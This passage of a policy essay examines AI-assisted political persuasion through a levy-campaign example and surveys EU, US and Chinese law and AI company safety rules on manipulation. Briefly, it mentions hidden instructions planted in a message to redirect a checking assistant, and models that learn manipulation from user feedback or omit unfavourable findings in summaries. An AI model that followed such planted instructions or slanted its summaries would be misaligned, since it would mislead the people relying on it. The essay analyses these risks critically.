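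A personal assistant could do this for everyone. When the campaign's message arrives, Walter's assistant could find the budget office's report, compare it with the text and tell him about the roadworks. Unlike the campaign's systems, it would have both his profile and A4. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol assessed a document of about 750 words for less than three cents. No one has tested whether such an assistant protects people from persuasion, and good detection doesn't show that it does.

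The assistant would be another selecting stage, perhaps the most powerful one, because it decides which messages Walter sees and what he learns about them. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether an assistant recommends an airline because it is the best choice or because the airline pays. If the assistant's summary left out just one unfavourable finding out of ten, the trusting reader in the earlier calculation would move from 50% to 60%. Everyone using the same assistant would move in the same direction, unlike the readers of competing leaflets. An operator could also hide instructions to the assistant in the message it is checking.

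Walter could reduce the risk by choosing an assistant whose maker sells no advertising and which links to all ten findings whenever it summarises some of them. Auditors could test it with the same matched accounts and repeated questions they use on other systems. But the people who most need this protection may be the least likely to set it up. Ines would need to know the service exists, pay for it, and let it read her messages.

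## Laws and company rules on manipulation by AI

Walter would need a checking assistant less if the law required the campaign or its suppliers to tell him about the roadworks. Even the European Union, which has some of the most detailed rules, has no law that clearly requires this. Several EU laws cover parts of the chain, but legislators wrote each one for a particular kind of product, company or advertisement. The table shows the status of these laws in early December 2026.

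| EU rule | Stage it mainly reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Any | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Narrating | Apply since August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for marking by older systems |
| AI Act, duties for systems meant to influence votes | Narrating, perhaps the others | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Selecting and targeting on platforms | Applies |
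| Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | Targeting | Applies since October 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Narrating and targeting in commerce | Proposed in November 2026 |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments left both bans unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that they added bans on AI systems that make child abuse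 material or sexual images of people without their consent.

To find a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish a technique, a distortion of behaviour, significant harm and a plausible causal link between them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each element, but the EU's courts have final authority.

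The levy texts contain no false statement, but they might still involve a prohibited technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Its examples of manipulative techniques include messages tailored to someone's personal data. The Commission also cites a ruling by the EU's top court that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, so a system that learns manipulative techniques from human feedback can fall under the ban, and so might the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings. The Commission is more lenient about a model that makes things up by accident, provided the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as elections.

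The distortion must be substantial, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission says that people need to know the available options and their risks and benefits to make an informed decision, and Walter's message left out the risk that mattered most to him. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets. But the Commission lets them consider a specific person if the manipulation is very tailored, which matters for a chain that sends everybody something different.

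A case about the levy would probably fail on harm. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and weighs its severity, scale and duration. If 100,000 households each paid $140 a year, the total would be $14 million, but the Commission also expects the effect on individuals to be significant. Walter's lost trade might be large enough, but it would result from a lawful public vote. An authority would therefore have to trace the vote's outcome to the campaign's texts and then treat that outcome as damage.

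Article 5(1)(b) does not require an appreciable impairment of the ability to decide, because the people it protects may already be less able to resist. The article would probably not help Ines. She earns little, but the Commission has in mind groups such as people in extreme poverty, people with unmanageable debts and migrants. It accepts that an operator can exploit such a group through a proxy, for instance by aiming predatory loans at poor postcodes. General facts such as somebody's phone model or travel habits don't qualify, and neither does loneliness, though exploiting loneliness could breach Article 5(1)(a).

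A company that breaches either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so heavy, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure but, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, doesn't restrict what people use AI for. It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI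 text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains.

William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the levy campaign used an agent to talk to Walter, he would learn who had sent it but not which findings it had received. The marking duty covers only final outputs. Machine-to-machine communication and intermediate outputs in closed production workflows are exempt, so the selecting system can pass on four findings out of ten without marking anything.

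The finished texts may also escape the rules on marking and labelling AI text. A voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply calls for a hidden watermark only in texts of at least 200 tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 150 English words. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a visible label if it is published on a newspaper's website. It is less clear whether a private message to Walter counts as published. Even if it does, a campaign can avoid the label if a competent person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to check the facts, but F3 and F5 are both true, so Walter's text could pass the review and go unlabelled without mentioning A4.

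### Systems built to influence votes

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This entry fits the levy chain better than any other provision in the Act. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, whether or not anyone can show that the system manipulates people. But the amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

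There is also an exception for systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics. Residents read what the narrating system writes, so it would probably count as high-risk. They never see the selecting system's ranking of the ten findings, so its supplier could argue that it is exempt, even though it dropped A4. The outcome may depend on whether an authority treats the chain as one system or three.

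### Feeds, assistants and profiled advertising

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the EU law that deals most directly with the selection of information. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation software uses and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. These services must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show.

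The Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. It also bans them from showing profiled advertisements to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Walter's shop and his drive to work aren't sensitive data in this sense, but a prediction that he will oppose the levy might be, since EU courts have treated inferred sensitive traits much like stated ones.

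The broadest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks from their design, including risks to elections and civic debate. The Commission can therefore examine a feed as a whole without having to identify a specific manipulative post or harmed person.

The European Commission has so far used these powers mostly against designs that keep people scrolling. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission made preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. In November, it reached a similar preliminary view of the "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The companies can still contest both findings. The Commission had already fined X €120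 million in December 2025, partly for defects in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that it is the first generative AI service under the Act's strictest rules, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. An assistant selects information and narrates it in the same answer, so the duty to assess systemic risks will cover both stages. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission starts to supervise the service.

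### Political advertising without Meta and Google

Regulation 2024/900 would affect the levy campaign more than the AI Act would, because the regulation covers local referendums and does not require proof of harm. Every political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor and the vote it concerns and links to further information. If the campaign targets the advertisement online, it must also disclose the targeting, the main criteria and any use of AI.

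Online targeting may use only personal data that the organisation responsible collected directly from the person, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans targeting people at least a year below voting age and profiling based on sensitive data. If the campaign bought Walter's profile, or had an AI agent build one from public websites, it would be illegal to use that profile to choose his advertisement, even if the facts in it were harmless. The campaign could still write to supporters who had signed up for its newsletter.

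Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both cited practical difficulties and legal uncertainty. The levy campaign, like other political campaigns in the EU, therefore can't find its audience with their advertising software, which is among the most powerful for targeting.

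It also removes a channel whose advertisements journalists could compare in a public archive. Campaigns can still publish ordinary posts, and the platforms' feeds will still determine who sees them. That probably favours campaigns that already have many followers or know how to provoke replies. A new group with a dull but accurate message about bus times can no longer pay to reach people on these platforms.

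### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would apply to commercial chains, such as one that sells loans or travel. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already bans such designs on online platforms, but the new rule would cover any business with an online interface. Article 12 would extend the limits on profiled advertising in the same way. The Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

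The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal covers only minors and sensitive data. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They also want closer study of whether it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

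The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the law would apply only a year after it took effect. It wouldn't cover the levy campaign, because the campaign sells nothing. It also might not protect Walter when an AI agent steers him to an expensive loan for his shop, because someone who borrows for a business generally doesn't count as a consumer.

### American law and the freedom to campaign

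In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission's policy on deception covers omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A lender that told Walter about a low monthly payment but hid a large fee could therefore break the law without saying anything false. Section 5 doesn't apply to a campaign that hides two years of roadworks, because persuading people to vote is not commerce.

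Federal rules on AI in politics are much narrower. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that the existing limits on robocalls cover calls with AI-generated voices. The Federal Election Commission declined the same year to write a special rule for AI, saying that the ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever the technology. The Election Commission's authority covers federal elections and not a vote on a city levy.

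States have gone further. By late 2025, 28 of them had laws on political deepfakes, but most of these apply to realistic fake images or recordings of candidates, so they would not cover the levy texts. A more relevant California law from 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing the bot. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable user could be misled, and Texas has banned AI systems intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The Texas provision explicitly addresses manipulation, but unlike the EU's ban, it requires intent.

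The First Amendment and federal law limit what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so courts may strike down more of them.

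In one of the leading precedents, Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a proposed school levy, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not ban anonymous leaflets of this kind. The Court has since upheld disclosure rules for some paid political advertising, so a state could probably require a campaign to name its sponsor in an advertisement. It would have much more trouble requiring the campaign to include A4.

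The Supreme Court also gave selection some protection in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's choice of which posts to display, under its own content standards, as a form of expression. It did not decide whether the same applies to software that responds only to what users click on, as much of the selection and targeting in a modern feed does.

### China's control of the feed

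China regulates selection much more directly. Since March 2022, services that use recommendation algorithms have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete tags about themselves. They may not use algorithms to influence public opinion by manipulating rankings or search results. Services able to shape opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry visible labels and hidden marks in its metadata, and platforms have had to check uploads for them.

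China's 2022 rules give users, on paper, some of the same choices that European users have. But they also tell companies to promote "mainstream values", which gives officials a say in what the algorithm should favour. The rules restrict influence by companies but largely not by the state, although Ohlberg's account of the opinion-steering industry shows that government offices are major customers for software that guides online discussion.

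### What AI companies have agreed to

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose models. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The definition of manipulation covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

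Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold only if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale. A chain that wins a few hundred votes for a transport levy would be far below this threshold.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its safety framework. It decided to track only capabilities that could cause severe harm that was measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. This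 approach is reasonable if the danger comes from customers, whom OpenAI can ban, but it works less well if the danger comes from the model itself or from an operator whose use never looks suspicious. Three months later, OpenAI signed the EU code, which required it to assess manipulation anyway.

Usage policies restrict much more of what ordinary campaigns do than these frameworks do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids political campaigning and lobbying, so the levy campaign couldn't use OpenAI's models to write even a balanced leaflet. Anthropic had a similar ban but narrowed it in September 2025 to deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Under that policy, the campaign could have a model write an honest text about night buses but not choose Ines to receive it. Neither policy binds an operator that runs another company's open model on its own machines.

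### Three firms and one missing finding

Suppose the levy campaign is in the EU and buys its selecting, narrating and targeting systems from three firms. The campaign connects the systems and instructs them to raise the yes vote.

| Question | Selecting firm | Narrating firm | Targeting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does its system receive? | All ten findings | Four findings | Finished texts and profiles |
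| Must it mark AI text? | No, if the workflow is closed | Yes, with exceptions for short text | No, if it writes none |
| Does it need consent for targeting data? | No | Only if it uses profiles | Yes |
| Will it have high-risk duties in 2027? | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful |
| Must it tell Walter about A4? | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |

Responsibility is clear in some cases. If the targeting firm uses profiles without consent, it breaks the rules on political advertising. If the narrating firm supplies a chatbot that hides that it is an AI, the firm breaches Article 50. The campaign must identify itself as the sponsor, and as a deployer it must not use any of the systems for prohibited manipulation.

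The missing finding is a harder case, because no firm had both A4 and Walter's profile. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. The selecting firm might be best placed to act on A4, but choosing favourable facts for a client is lawful.

Much may depend on who assembled the chain. If the narrating firm bought the other two systems and sold all three as a single product under its own name, it would be the provider of the whole product. From December 2027, it would need written agreements with most component suppliers that promised it the information and technical access it needs to comply. It could then demand to know how the selecting system had filtered the findings. If the campaign connected the systems itself, it might become the provider and inherit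 those duties. A small local group may have neither the staff nor the knowledge to carry them out.

Authorities could also assess each product separately and find that none breaks the law. The AI Act doesn't rule this out. Its ban covers combinations of techniques, but it refers to "an AI system", not several systems with different owners. No court has yet decided how the ban applies to a chain like this one.

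### Would a broader ban catch ordinary campaigners?

A legislator could close this gap by banning any AI-assisted message that leaves out facts important to its recipient, but campaigners have always left out such facts. A leaflet for the levy doesn't list the arguments against it, and a canvasser talks to shopkeepers about trade and to night workers about buses. In both cases, the campaigners are also trying to stir people's feelings. Such a ban would also let officials decide which missing facts were important, perhaps during a campaign about their own policy. An opponent of the levy, for example, might have to defend every text to the city that proposed the levy.

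The EU says its bans don't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission says persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and respects people's ability to judge for themselves. It adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. That last condition suits a shop that recommends music better than it suits politics, where a campaign may honestly want voters to give something up for somebody else's benefit. Many political leaflets wouldn't fit the description. In practice, the bans' requirement of significant harm protects them, but it also leaves Walter without a remedy.

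Another reply is to regulate conduct instead of content. A rule against fake identities, hidden sponsors or the use of personal data without consent applies equally to supporters and opponents, and no official has to judge their arguments. Regulation 2024/900 mostly works this way. But a campaign can meet every condition and still send Walter a misleading selection of information.

A law could require the line suggested earlier, which tells readers that a text uses four of ten findings. This would address the problem more directly than requiring balance, and it would be less intrusive. But most political arguments have no fixed list of findings like the budget office's, so somebody would have to decide what counts as the full set. American courts might also treat the required line as compelled speech.
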